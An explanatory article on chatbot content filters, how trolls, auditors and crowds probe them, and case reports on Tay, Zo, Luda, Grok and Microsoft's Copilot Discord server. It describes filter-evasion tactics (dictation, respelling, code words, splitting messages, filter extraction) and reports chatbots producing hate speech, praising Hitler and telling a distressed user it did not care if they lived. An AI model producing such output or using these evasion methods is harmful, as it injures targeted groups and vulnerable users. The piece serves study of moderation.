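# How trolling and systematic probing expose a chatbot's hidden content filters

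## Chatbot filters and the people who test them

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, so the models also pick up its abuse and falsehoods. Companies that offer chatbots to the public therefore add content filters, mechanisms that block, alter or refuse a chatbot's input or output based on its content. These filters stop slurs, sexual material, threats and, in some countries, political subjects, under rules that users normally cannot read.

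People discover the rules anyway, along with the mistakes in them. Some want to make a chatbot say something appalling, like the users who got Microsoft's Tay to post abuse in 2016 and later trolled its more restricted successor, Zo. Others work patiently, like the researcher who recovered the hidden word list in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Many are just annoyed that an ordinary question got no answer. How much they can learn depends on where the filter sits and what the user sees when it is triggered.

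### From the message to the reply

When a user types a question, an input check may screen it before it reaches the language model. If the question passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the chatbot, which users normally do not see. The model then writes a reply or declines to. An output check may screen the reply before the user sees it. A chatbot that searches the web can have another check between the search results and the reply.

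A word list is a filter that blocks text containing any entry on a fixed list. It takes almost no computing power to run and ignores meaning. A classifier is a trained model that scores text for a kind of content, such as hatred or self-harm, and blocks it above a set threshold. It can catch an insult made of innocent words, but nobody can find its mistakes by reading a list. Both filters are separate from the language model, so an operator can change them without retraining it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) calls this the main advantage of outside classifiers, but warns that they cover only the categories and examples their makers supplied, which leaves gaps in some languages and for subtler harms.

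Trained refusal is a chatbot's learned tendency to decline certain requests without a separate filter. Because a language model chooses its words with some randomness, the chatbot may refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. A system-prompt rule is even looser. The operator writes "discuss only library services" into the instructions, and the model usually complies, but nothing outside the model enforces the rule.

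Commercial services filter both prompts and replies. Microsoft does this in Azure OpenAI, which companies use to build on OpenAI's models, by running the user's prompt and the model's completion through a set of classifiers. By default, the classifiers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm filter prompts and completions rated "medium" severity or higher. The check for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions applies only to prompts, and the check for protected text and code applies only to completions. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chatbots in March 2025 (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen). All five blocked some questions at the input and some replies at the output, and three also blocked after the web search.

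Where a filter is placed greatly affects how much it stops. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested one Microsoft classifier before the model, after it, and in both places, on 1,250 single-message exchanges. Annotators wrote the messages for the test, and about half were harmful. Without a filter, 3.7 per cent of the exchanges ended in a harmful reply. An input check reduced this to 1.3 per cent but blocked 49.8 per cent of the exchanges. An output check blocked only 9.6 per cent and left 2.4 per cent harmful. Using both blocked 52.1 per cent and left 1.0 per cent harmful.

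Trained refusal probably explains the gap. Only 37 of the 618 harmful messages drew a harmful reply, so an input check stops hundreds of exchanges that the model would have handled safely anyway. It also doesn't help with the nine harmless messages that drew harmful replies, including a plain remark about a historical torture instrument, which the model answered by describing the injuries. These rates come from a deliberately nasty collection of messages. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs, the two checks together blocked about 0.15 per cent of them and the output check alone about 0.11 per cent.

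An output check has its own weakness when a chatbot can take actions, because the bot may have sent an email or placed an order before the check reads its reply. The check is the last barrier for the reply itself, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that it can still stop a bad answer after an attack has influenced the system.

### The library bot, false blocks and misses

A hypothetical public library runs a help bot that answers questions about loans, opening hours and books. Its operator has given it a word list with 1,000 entries and a classifier that scores each message from 0 to 1 and blocks it at 0.8 or above. Both filters check the message before it reaches the language model. Whichever filter blocks it, the user sees the same reply: "Please ask a member of staff." The user can't see the list entries, the scores or the threshold.

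A false block is harmless text that a filter stops, such as a request for a history of lynching that happens to contain a listed word. A miss is text that a filter should stop but lets through, such as a cruel message about a named librarian that contains no listed word and scores only 0.7. Adding entries to the word list will catch some misses but create new false blocks. The operator can adjust the classifier more finely by moving its threshold. Suppose the library receives 10,000 messages and should stop 100 of them. The table uses invented numbers for the classifier alone.

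| Classifier blocks at | Harmful messages stopped | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 396 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful messages but also blocks 297 more harmless ones. Raising it to 0.95 blocks almost no harmless messages but misses half of the harmful ones. As long as some harmless messages score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can eliminate both errors. At 0.8, the classifier blocks only 1 per cent of harmless messages, yet 99 of the 179 messages it blocks are harmless, because harmless messages are so much more common.

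The same thing happens with real text. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the output check stopped 120 of 1,250 replies. Annotators had judged 46 of the 1,250 harmful, and 30 of those got through, which leaves 16 harmful replies among the 120 and 104 that were harmless or at most mild. The paper itself gives a much lower figure for false blocks, 26, because it counts only exchanges in which the user's own message was harmless. Both ways of counting are defensible, but they differ by a factor of four, and a comparison of false-block rates between two papers is worth little until one knows which way each of them counted. (The researchers also tried other thresholds. They moved the line for what counts as harmful along with the line for blocking, so those results do not isolate the trade that the invented table shows.)

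### Why operators hide the details

The main argument for keeping a filter's rules secret is that outsiders could misuse them. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) identifies two motives for an attacker. One is to learn how the filter works in order to get past it later. The other is to steal it, since a good filter takes work to build and a competitor might want a copy. Publishing a word list would also mean publishing a page of slurs and sensitive names, and people would argue over every entry. Secrecy offers only limited protection, however, because Yao and colleagues closely imitated the filters of three commercial systems using only the systems' replies.

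Hiding everything about a filter also makes it hard to check. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that operators state whether a filter reads prompts, replies or both, which categories it covers, where the threshold lies, and what happens to rejected text. Microsoft publishes most of this for its default settings, and when a request is blocked, the error sent to the developer names the category responsible. Publishing these details helps attackers less than it might seem, because someone who knows that the threshold is "medium" still does not know how the classifier will score a particular sentence.

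### Reactions, answers and rules

Trolling is feeding a chatbot provocative content to get an embarrassing or offensive reaction, and a troll stops after getting a good screenshot of one. Probing is sending inputs to learn from the reactions where a filter's limits lie, so a block is as useful as an answer. Researchers usually call it jailbreaking when people want the forbidden answer itself. Jailbreakers may probe along the way, but they stop once they have that answer.

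Fuzzing is automated probing with many generated or varied inputs. Filter extraction means working from outside to recover a filter's rules or build a copy that makes similar decisions. Someone extracting the library bot's filters would reconstruct much of the 1,000-entry list, or train a second classifier that blocks roughly the same messages as the original does at a threshold of 0.8.

Stacking means combining several sensitive topics or words in one message or conversation. People do it for different reasons. Trolls stack because several taboos together are more shocking than one, while someone seeking a forbidden answer may hope the mixture confuses the filter. Stacking is a poor way to learn the filter's rule, because if a message with five sensitive words is blocked, the tester can't tell which word triggered the block.

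People's aims are hard to tell from a chat log. A reader might ask the library bot about a medieval massacre, be referred to a member of staff, and reword the question. She wants a book, so she is neither trolling nor probing, and if the refusal was a false block, the answer was never forbidden. But her second message reveals what a probe would, that one wording fails and another passes. The operator's log shows two similar messages and no motive. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) faced this problem on a gaming platform where players chat with one another. Its researchers selected users with at least seven masked messages, reasoning that people whom the filter has already stopped are more likely to try to evade it. The count only showed them where to look, so they read the surrounding conversation by hand, 12,612 messages from 94 users, to work out what each user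 was doing.

An audit is systematic probing by researchers who want to document what a system blocks. Ablove and colleagues compiled 80 sensitive questions with the help of three experts, prepared each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and had a program type all 240 into each of the five chatbots five times, for about 6,000 tests. They plainly wanted to learn the rule. The typing was automatic, but this falls short of fuzzing because people chose the questions one by one and the list was short. An auditor differs from an attacker on reconnaissance in what they do with the results, which the operator cannot see in the traffic. Yao and colleagues assume that a defender may inspect queries and cut off clients who look hostile, which would probably cut off some auditors too.

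A crowd can test a filter thoroughly even when nobody in it is studying the filter. When thousands of people send a bot the same rude joke because a friend's screenshot was funny, each of them wants a reaction, so each is trolling, at least if the joke is meant to embarrass the bot or its owner. A harmless catchphrase would not count, however often people repeated it. People change the wording a little as they pass the joke on and share the versions that worked, so within a day the crowd may have tested more variations than a patient researcher would in a month. The definitions still hold for each person, but they are little help in judging the risk to the operator, which comes from the sum of the messages.

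### Signs of a filter at work

The wording of a refusal is the most studied sign of a hidden filter. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined 156,486 replies from 14 models, mostly from 2024, to requests for information about political figures. They took an error message, or a stock sentence repeated word for word across many different questions, as evidence of a separate filter, and a freshly worded refusal as evidence of training. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Stock sentences came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. Every model produced some freshly worded refusals.

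This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can fail in both directions. Hu and colleagues collected their replies with outside filtering switched off, and GPT-4 still gave only a stock apology that it could not assist with the request, so a trained refusal can evidently be as repetitive as a programmed message. Ablove and colleagues also found that a DeepSeek input block carried no warning and looked on the screen like an ordinary refusal. They could tell the two apart only by examining the data sent between the browser and the service.

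Masking words reveals more about a filter than a refusal does. Roblox replaces unsafe text with hash signs, often in only part of a message, so the user can see which part triggered the filter.

Deleted replies come from output checks. Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the operator must either hold the text back until the check has finished or show it and risk having to withdraw it. In Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, the reply sometimes appeared briefly before an error message replaced it. Microsoft (2023) described the same problem with a faster mode, offered only to approved customers, in which the filter runs alongside the reply. The signal to block arrives late, so users may already have seen some harmful text. Holding the text back delays the reply, but a delay alone is weak evidence of a filter because a busy server or a web search can also cause one.

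An abrupt change of subject can be quite open. Baidu-Chat and Doubao displayed notices suggesting that the user talk about something else.

Repeating a question can help show whether a filter checks the user's input or the model's output. When Ablove and colleagues asked the same question five times, the input blocks in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao recurred every time, but only 29 of 349 questions blocked at the output were blocked there on all five tries. The input filter receives identical text each time, while the output filter receives a new reply, and some replies are milder than others.

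Some filtering can't be seen in the conversation, because a chatbot may answer fluently but leave out the awkward part. Noels and colleagues looked for such omissions by comparing models, counting one when a reply lacked an accusation or a credit that at least 80 per cent of the models had mentioned. A single user has no such comparison. Even the comparison is weak evidence of filtering, because the researchers did not control for length, and three of the models with high omission rates also gave shorter answers on average.

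## Case reports of chatbots trolled in public

Most people know about chatbot filters from public failures. Typically, a bot posts something vile, users share screenshots, reporters ask questions and the company issues a statement. For four chatbots and one company chat server between 2016 and 2026, there is enough evidence to trace what users sent, what failed and what the operator then changed.

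### Tay's repeat command

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company wanted Tay to pick up habits of speech from the people who talked to it. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes a Microsoft vice president, Peter Lee, who wrote that the company had "implemented a lot of filtering" and stress-tested the bot. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared replies for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner in a police chokehold. But organised trolls flooded Tay with slurs and far-right slogans, Tay repeated them, and Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours.

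Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* mentions two ways trolls could manipulate Tay. They could use its "repeat after me" function to dictate the exact words of a tweet, or exploit the fact that it learned immediately from new information. These problems need different fixes. Microsoft could have removed the repeat function in an afternoon, but material the bot learned from trolls can reappear later in a conversation with someone else.

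eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how Tay began by parroting and ended by generating offensive remarks of its own. On Tay's first day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review teased it for failing to choose between two pop singers, and it replied with a remark about rape. Nobody had dictated the reply in that exchange, but this doesn't prove that trolls had taught it to Tay, because the words could have come from the text Microsoft used to build the bot.

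Microsoft's statements don't settle whether Tay learned from users or repeated what they dictated. A spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and Lee, in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability in Tay". Either phrase could describe dictation or learning. Later retellings are more definite. According to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), for example, users "deliberately trained" Tay to say racist things. Some users may have done so, but a tweet that a user dictated isn't evidence of training.

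Microsoft deleted some of the tweets, apologised, and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter five days later during a test, and Tay tweeted about drugs. Pandorabots, a chatbot company, told Quartz that trolls had organised several times to corrupt its bot Mitsuku and had failed, because a human supervisor must approve anything the bot retains for all users. Pandorabots has an interest in promoting its own product, but the safeguard does address the part of Tay's problem that came from learning from users.

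### Zo and the barred subjects

After Tay failed, MIT Technology Review reported a simple fix suggested by the AI expert Azeem Azhar, which was to have a chatbot refuse to respond to certain words or give a stock answer. Tay's successor, Zo, behaved much like this. Microsoft released Zo a few months later on Messenger, Kik and other services, gave it the persona of a teenage girl, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion.

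In 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter got Microsoft's chatbot Zo to talk about politics and religion. According to Neowin, the reporter typed the name of the politician Sarah Palin, and Zo declined to discuss politics. The reporter then asked what Zo thought about healthcare, and Zo replied, in its fourth message, that the Quran was very violent. Zo also offered a view on the capture of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said such replies were rare and that it had taken action.

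A year later a writer for Quartz, who had been chatting with Zo on and off for more than a year, described the opposite fault. Zo was sympathetic when she said she sometimes got bullied, but told her to stop talking about religion or politics when she added that it was for being Muslim. It gave a friendly answer when she mentioned plans to go to church on Sunday, but brushed her off when she mentioned a song that had played at her bar mitzvah. If she persisted, Zo left the conversation. Because she changed one detail and kept most of the message, she could see which detail changed Zo's response.

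From the outside, Zo's rule looked like a word list applied to the user's message. It blocked "Muslim" and "bar mitzvah" in any context, which made false blocks inevitable. The question about healthcare got through, presumably because that word wasn't on the list, and nothing stopped Zo from raising a barred subject in its reply. A check on the output might have caught this, although an exact match might have missed it because Zo misspelled the Quran's name. A longer input list would not have helped, because the question was innocent. Microsoft's description of Zo mentions machine learning and semantic models as well as rules, so the mechanism may have been less crude than its behaviour suggested.

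Microsoft softened some of Zo's reactions shortly after Quartz asked about them. Zo then tried to change the subject when a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, but it still eventually left the conversation. Microsoft declined to explain why "bar mitzvah" caused trouble. Zo's reactions mostly hurt the people whom trolls had used Tay to insult.

### Luda's borrowed sentences

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, launched Lee Luda (sometimes spelled Iruda in English) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Before the launch, the company ran a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people, picked out biased and violent words from their conversations, and barred Luda from using them. After the launch, by the company's count, 820,000 people talked to the bot. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, admitted to Chae (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that the list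 of barred words had been insufficient.

By 8 January, users of an online forum were trading advice on how to draw Luda into sexual conversations despite the banned words. Kim replied that he had expected abuse, that no list of keywords could stop all of it, and that his staff were adding missed words. Later screenshots showed Luda calling lesbians disgusting and Black people creepy, and answering a question about disability by saying that disabled people had to die. Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January and suspended the service, less than three weeks after the launch.

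People immediately compared Luda with Tay, but Kim rejected the comparison, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations with users. The South Korean privacy regulator's findings about how Luda was built support him. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains that Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from its other apps. It then filled a database with 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and Luda replied by selecting one of them. If so, the trolls didn't have to teach Luda anything and only needed to find a question to which a stored message was an offensive answer.

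This also helps explain why the word list failed. "I really hate them" contains no word that a sensible operator would ban. It could be a good reply to a question about mosquitoes, but it is hateful in reply to a question about lesbians. Kim made nearly the same point to Chae with a sentence about disliking a person, which could be discriminatory or not depending on what came before it. To catch such a reply, a filter has to read it together with the question.

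Users provoked these answers to varying degrees. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that some people encouraged Luda to make discriminatory comments. Choi's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* describes a widely shared screenshot in which a user asks why Luda dislikes lesbians. The question invites the answer, but the user had not disguised anything, and an obvious leading question about a minority is among the first things a tester would try.

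In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time, for eight breaches of privacy law in its use of people's messages, not for hate speech. Scatter Lab rebuilt the bot to compose new sentences instead of reusing stored ones, and had three people check each piece of training data for discrimination. It also planned to train the bot on the hostile messages themselves, which carries its own risks. Luda was back in service by 2023, according to KISO (2023), a self-regulatory body for South Korea's internet companies, which published ethics guidelines for chatbots that year.

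### Grok and the lines in its instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July holiday weekend in 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new line told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* (The Decoder) describes one exchange in which a user asked how to deal with an alleged activist who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of white children in a flood, and Grok recommended Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and began deleting posts.

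The new line about political incorrectness seemed the obvious cause, and xAI removed it from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. But at the end of the week, the company blamed different instructions. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought old instructions back into the code through which Grok read X posts, and that they stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers looked for the instructions responsible by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes.

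According to xAI, three instructions together made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Grok was to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. A troll could in effect set the tone of Grok's answer by opening a thread with abuse. On this account, the current thread alone was enough to influence Grok's replies, whereas Tay could carry what it absorbed into later conversations.

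The timing slightly favours xAI's account. If the published line was added over the weekend, Grok had it for a day or more before the worst posts, which came within hours of the faulty update. But Fortune (2025) cites Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks to the public, who dated the change in the published prompt to Monday 7 July, which would mean the two possible causes were introduced at nearly the same time. They may also have worked together, since one of the three old lines and the new one encourage the same kind of answer. The Decoder noted that the prompt for the next model, Grok 4, still permitted well-supported "politically incorrect" statements, so xAI evidently did not think this permission alone had caused the posts.

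xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt. A week after the posts it had to make another change. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, and its searches picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) quotes the company's account and the line it added, which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on what earlier versions of Grok had said. The first failure had become part of the material from which the next model drew its answers.

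### The banned nickname on Microsoft's server

The "Microslop" filter blocked messages written by people rather than a chatbot's replies. "Microslop" is a nickname that mocks Microsoft's enthusiasm for AI, "slop" being slang for worthless machine-made content. Microsoft runs a server for users of its Copilot assistant on Discord, a group-chat service. Around 1 March 2026, Windows Latest (2026) noticed that the server was blocking any message containing the nickname. Blocked messages never appeared in the channel, and only the sender saw a notice that the message contained an inappropriate phrase.

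Windows Latest posted about this on X, and people came to the server to try variations, including simple respellings that got through. Testing was easy because the notice appeared immediately with the reason, so anyone could try a new version within seconds and show the others what had worked. Moderators stopped some accounts from posting, then hid the message history and closed parts of the server. Kotaku (2026) found that the server had stopped accepting new members.

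The lockdown was short. PC Gamer's *Microsoft banned the word 'Microslop' in its Copilot Discord server* reports that people used the word freely during the ten minutes its writer watched the server. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally kicked off a Copilot revolt* (2026) also found the word unblocked, but users were flooding the server with spam, some of it sexual, and the writer thought the server was largely unusable. The lockdown and then the spam kept ordinary members from getting help with Copilot.

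Microsoft said that spammers had attacked the server with walls of text, and that it then added temporary filters for selected terms to slow them down. Kotaku could not establish what set off the first wave, though it suspected a popular X post from 28 February. It reported that the flood of variations began after news of the ban got out. Both accounts can be true, since the filters may have been a reasonable response to the first wave and also caused a second.

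### Who is to blame

Operators tend to attribute such incidents to users. Microsoft did so with Tay, Copilot and, later, its Discord server. Fortune (2024) reported that in February 2024 Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether he or she lived or died, and gave another user mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft replied that users had deliberately tried to fool the bot with "a small number of prompts" and that it had strengthened its filters. Musk similarly wrote in July 2025 that Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

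Miller and colleagues reject this excuse even when it is true. They had argued since 2008 that people who release learning software share responsibility for what it does, and that not knowing how it will behave is itself an ethical lapse. Such software changes with its input, so its makers should always expect someone to make it behave badly. On this view, Lee's mention of filters and stress tests counts against Microsoft because it shows the company knew harm was possible. They think Microsoft should have tested Tay on volunteers in a controlled setting first, and they compare its release to an experiment on people that no university review board would have approved.

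Miller and colleagues called for human monitoring during Tay's first 24 hours, which they say would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. That holds only if a person approves each tweet before it appears, because someone who merely watches the account sees a bad tweet when everyone else does. Prior approval would have worked, but it would have slowed Tay to the speed of its reviewers, and Microsoft might well have decided that such a bot was not worth launching. Miller and colleagues would accept that result, since they say they prefer such software to be "boringly predictable".

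Luda and Grok do not fit the strict form of the argument, because neither seems to have learned its remarks from users as it went along, but the broader claim that abuse is foreseeable still applies to them. Kim said he had foreseen it. Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the Korean internet company Daum, answered that the company was more at fault for releasing the service anyway, and he called for its suspension until someone had audited it for discrimination. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, compared Grok with Tay from nine years earlier and said that hate speech is bound to appear unless developers deliberately guard against it.

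The two sides mostly agree that trolls organised and that this was predictable, so it is more useful to ask what the user typed just before the bad reply. If a troll dictated a slur to Tay through a function Microsoft supplied, both deserve some of the blame. Manipulation is a much weaker excuse for Zo, which brought up the Quran after a question about healthcare, and for Grok, which in some cases produced Nazi references without any prompting, according to Engadget. The "small number of prompts" defence doesn't help much in Copilot's case either, because the PTSD reply would have been dangerous to even one sincere user.

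### What the screenshots leave out

None of these reports includes a failure rate. Microsoft told Quartz that Zo had taken part in more than 100 million conversations. If one in a million had gone badly wrong, there would have been about 100 bad conversations, and at one in ten thousand there would have been about 10,000. The press coverage could have looked the same either way, because a reporter needs only a handful of examples. Microsoft described the failures as "rare" for Zo and "a small number" for Copilot, but gave no counts.

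The reports also over-represent failures that make a good story. A bot that insults a minority gets into the news, but when a filter blocks a user's message, the user usually has nothing worth sharing and leaves. Zo's false blocks became public because one writer kept testing the bot for a year. The reports also tend to miss failed attacks, and those on Mitsuku are on record only because its maker told a reporter about them.

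Screenshots of private chats are harder to verify than public posts. Many people could see Tay's and Grok's posts before the companies deleted them, but Zo and Luda talked in private, so outsiders had only the screenshots that users chose to publish. The AI Incident Database's *Scatter Lab* entry describes Luda's remarks as "allegedly shown in screenshots". Kim told Chae that of about 20 controversial screenshots, 19 were manipulated or had parts blurred out. However, he was answering a question about leaked personal information, and his company had already apologised for the discriminatory remarks. His figure also needs some caution because the regulator found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to remove names and phone numbers from the training data, although the company maintained that it had stripped them from the messages.

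A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it may leave out the messages that led up to the reply. The best check is to ask the same system the question again. The Decoder reports that The New York Times did something similar with Grok, asking it 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Grok's answers changed with the prompts. This was possible because xAI publishes those prompts and still offered the model, but the newspaper could not test the older instructions that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July. Nobody can ask the old Luda the disputed questions again, because Scatter Lab decided within days of the suspension to discard the bot's database and conversation model, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. That decision was probably right for the people whose messages the company had used.

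## What chat logs show about trolls and probing

Chat logs include the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can measure how often a bot fails, which screenshots of failures don't show. They can also follow one person from message to message. Logs from Roblox, the gaming platform that replaces unsafe text with hash signs, show how players react when a filter blocks their text.

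### Two million lines of Roblox chat

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, researchers filmed the chat window on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used software to turn the video into text. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 messages, about 4.3 per cent, and the rate ranged from 3.0 to 6.3 per cent across the games. Because Roblox masks a message before anyone else sees it, the recordings don't show what was under the hash signs, so nobody can tell from them how many of the blocks were false.

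To look for misses, the researchers divided the chat into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines and had a language model mark the unsafe ones. According to the paper, it marked 7,254, nearly 19 per cent, with bullying, grooming, sexual content and threats among the commonest kinds. That number is shaky. The paper's breakdown of the model's labels has only 5,208 conversations in the "absolutely unsafe" class. The figure of 7,254 also appears as the total of a table in which one conversation can count under several headings, so it may be a count of labels. (The headings actually add up to 6,780.)

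The model also made many mistakes. On 2,000 conversations that people had labelled, only 31 per cent of those it marked were unsafe, and it missed 29 per cent of the unsafe ones. When the researchers later read 440 marked conversations by hand, 322, or 73 per cent, were unsafe. The rate may be higher because they read only the conversations about which the model was most confident. At 31 per cent, about 1,600 of the 5,208 conversations would be unsafe, and at 73 per cent, about 3,800, not counting those the model missed. The paper calls its findings a lower bound on the harm, which is fair for the 322 conversations that someone checked but not for the 7,254.

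Even the smallest of these numbers is worrying on a platform full of children. The filter struggles because few lines in these conversations would look dangerous on their own, which was also the problem with Luda's stored sentences. In one conversation, two players went from saying they wanted to see each other to asking for an address.

### Trying again after a block

The researchers manually read the chats of 94 users whose messages were repeatedly masked. Many of these users responded to a block by trying again. They reworded the message, changed the spelling, switched to code words or, most often, spread the meaning over several lines.

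The paper lists probing separately, as trial and error with several versions of a blocked term. One player tried to name another chat app, complained when the name was masked, and then began describing the app instead. Other players tested whether they could mention a city. They could tell at once from the hash signs, just as people testing Microsoft's Discord server could tell from its notice.

Some of the people who tried again after a block may have meant no harm. When Roblox's filter replaced one player's first name with hash signs, the player reordered the sentence and the name got through. Roblox has good reason to stop children from giving out personal details, and the first block was probably correct under its rules, but the player may only have been making an introduction.

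The paper doesn't report how many of the 94 users probed the filter. The researchers stopped reading when further users revealed no new techniques, which is a sensible way to compile a catalogue but can't show what share of users probed. Even the catalogue could be distorted, because many players are young and spell badly, and an innocent mistake can look like evasion. The software could also have missed real attempts. To avoid counting the same message twice, it discarded any line more than 85 per cent similar to another, so if a player sent a long message again with one small change, one of the attempts could be missing from the record.

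The study found that a small number of users sent most of the masked messages, and that some of them continued after many blocks. Case reports can't show this repetition, because a reporter who saw one of those messages would have had no way to tell a persistent offender from someone having a bad day.

The main limit of the Roblox evidence for anyone building a chatbot is that these players were trying to get messages past an automatic filter so that other people would understand them. Someone who provokes a chatbot is trying to influence whatever writes the reply. Chatbot users probably also try again, since this requires only a visible block and some patience, but the Roblox evidence can't show how common this is.

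### How much of the chatbot traffic is hostile

Several public collections of chatbot conversations allow a rough count, though mostly of toxic text, which is not quite the same as hostility. *WildChat* (2024) collected about a million conversations with ChatGPT and ran two toxicity classifiers over the users' messages. One flagged 8.12 per cent of messages and the other 6.05 per cent. Only 3.73 per cent were flagged by both, while 10.46 per cent were flagged by at least one, so the share counted as toxic nearly triples if one classifier's flag is enough.

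Most of these messages were probably not attacks on the chatbot. Of those that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5 per cent were sexual. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied how people ask for stories, using a later version of the same collection with 4.7 million conversations. It found that 43.5 per cent of story requests were sexually explicit, compared with 8.5 per cent of all prompts in the collection. Many explicit prompts were in the part labelled "nontoxic". The labels therefore count a lot of erotic fiction as toxic but also miss a lot of it, and neither error has much to do with trolling.

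Pooling more data doesn't solve this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six collections with 2.2 million conversations. In 110,229 of them, about 5 per cent, a classifier scored the user's text as toxic, and in a third of those the reply was toxic too. The paper counts all 110,229 as jailbreak attempts and those with toxic replies as successful, regardless of what the user wanted. By this rule, a lewd story that the chatbot continues without objection is a successful jailbreak, while a polite request for forbidden instructions is a normal conversation. The paper found that toxic messages are no more complex than other messages, but those other messages could easily include carefully worded attacks. The finding therefore doesn't establish the paper's main conclusion, that jailbreaks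 are no more complex than ordinary chat.

Two of the six collections came from participants at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and a third from a website that encouraged people to post their "wildest" conversations with ChatGPT. When Creo and colleagues read a sample by hand, they found that even in these collections, most conversations were not attacks. People asked general questions or tested what the system could do, which the researchers thought was likely preparation for a later attempt. If they are right, much of the probing in these logs is labeled "normal".

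*ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, found toxic user text in between 6.8 and 9.7 per cent of conversations, depending on the detector. These results suggest that between one in twenty and one in ten conversations in the public collections contain text that a classifier flags as toxic. They don't give the share of trolls, because such classifiers measure whether text is toxic and not whether the user is directing it at the assistant, as *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out. A user who pastes in an abusive email and asks for help with a reply can trigger one. The figures are even less useful for counting people who probe, because a good test message may be polite.

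Logs are better at showing who started an exchange, which matters for the argument about blame. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined dialogues with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and looked for the first message in each dialogue that a classifier scored as harmful. Users wrote it far more often than the bots did. The bots then played along in 45 to 70 per cent of cases and rarely refused. Operators of companion bots are therefore often right that users start the trouble, but they can still change how readily the bots join in. In the WildChat conversations that Creo and colleagues followed over time, users' messages stayed about as toxic as before, while the replies became less toxic in June 2023. The researchers attribute this change to an update of the underlying models.

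### When toxic commenters talk to a chatbot

For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. When moderators removed a user's comment and a classifier also rated it toxic, the researchers invited the user to chat with a bot about their online behaviour. They sent 7,393 invitations between August 2023 and April 2024, and 893 people agreed to take part. Of these, 553 got a chatbot and the rest served as a control group.

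Trolling or hostility appeared in 21 per cent of the conversations. People swore at the bot, dismissed it or tried to jailbreak it. That is high compared with the public logs, but these participants were selected because they had recently made a toxic comment. One said they enjoyed venting "from the safety of a keyboard", and others said that the people they insulted had deserved it.

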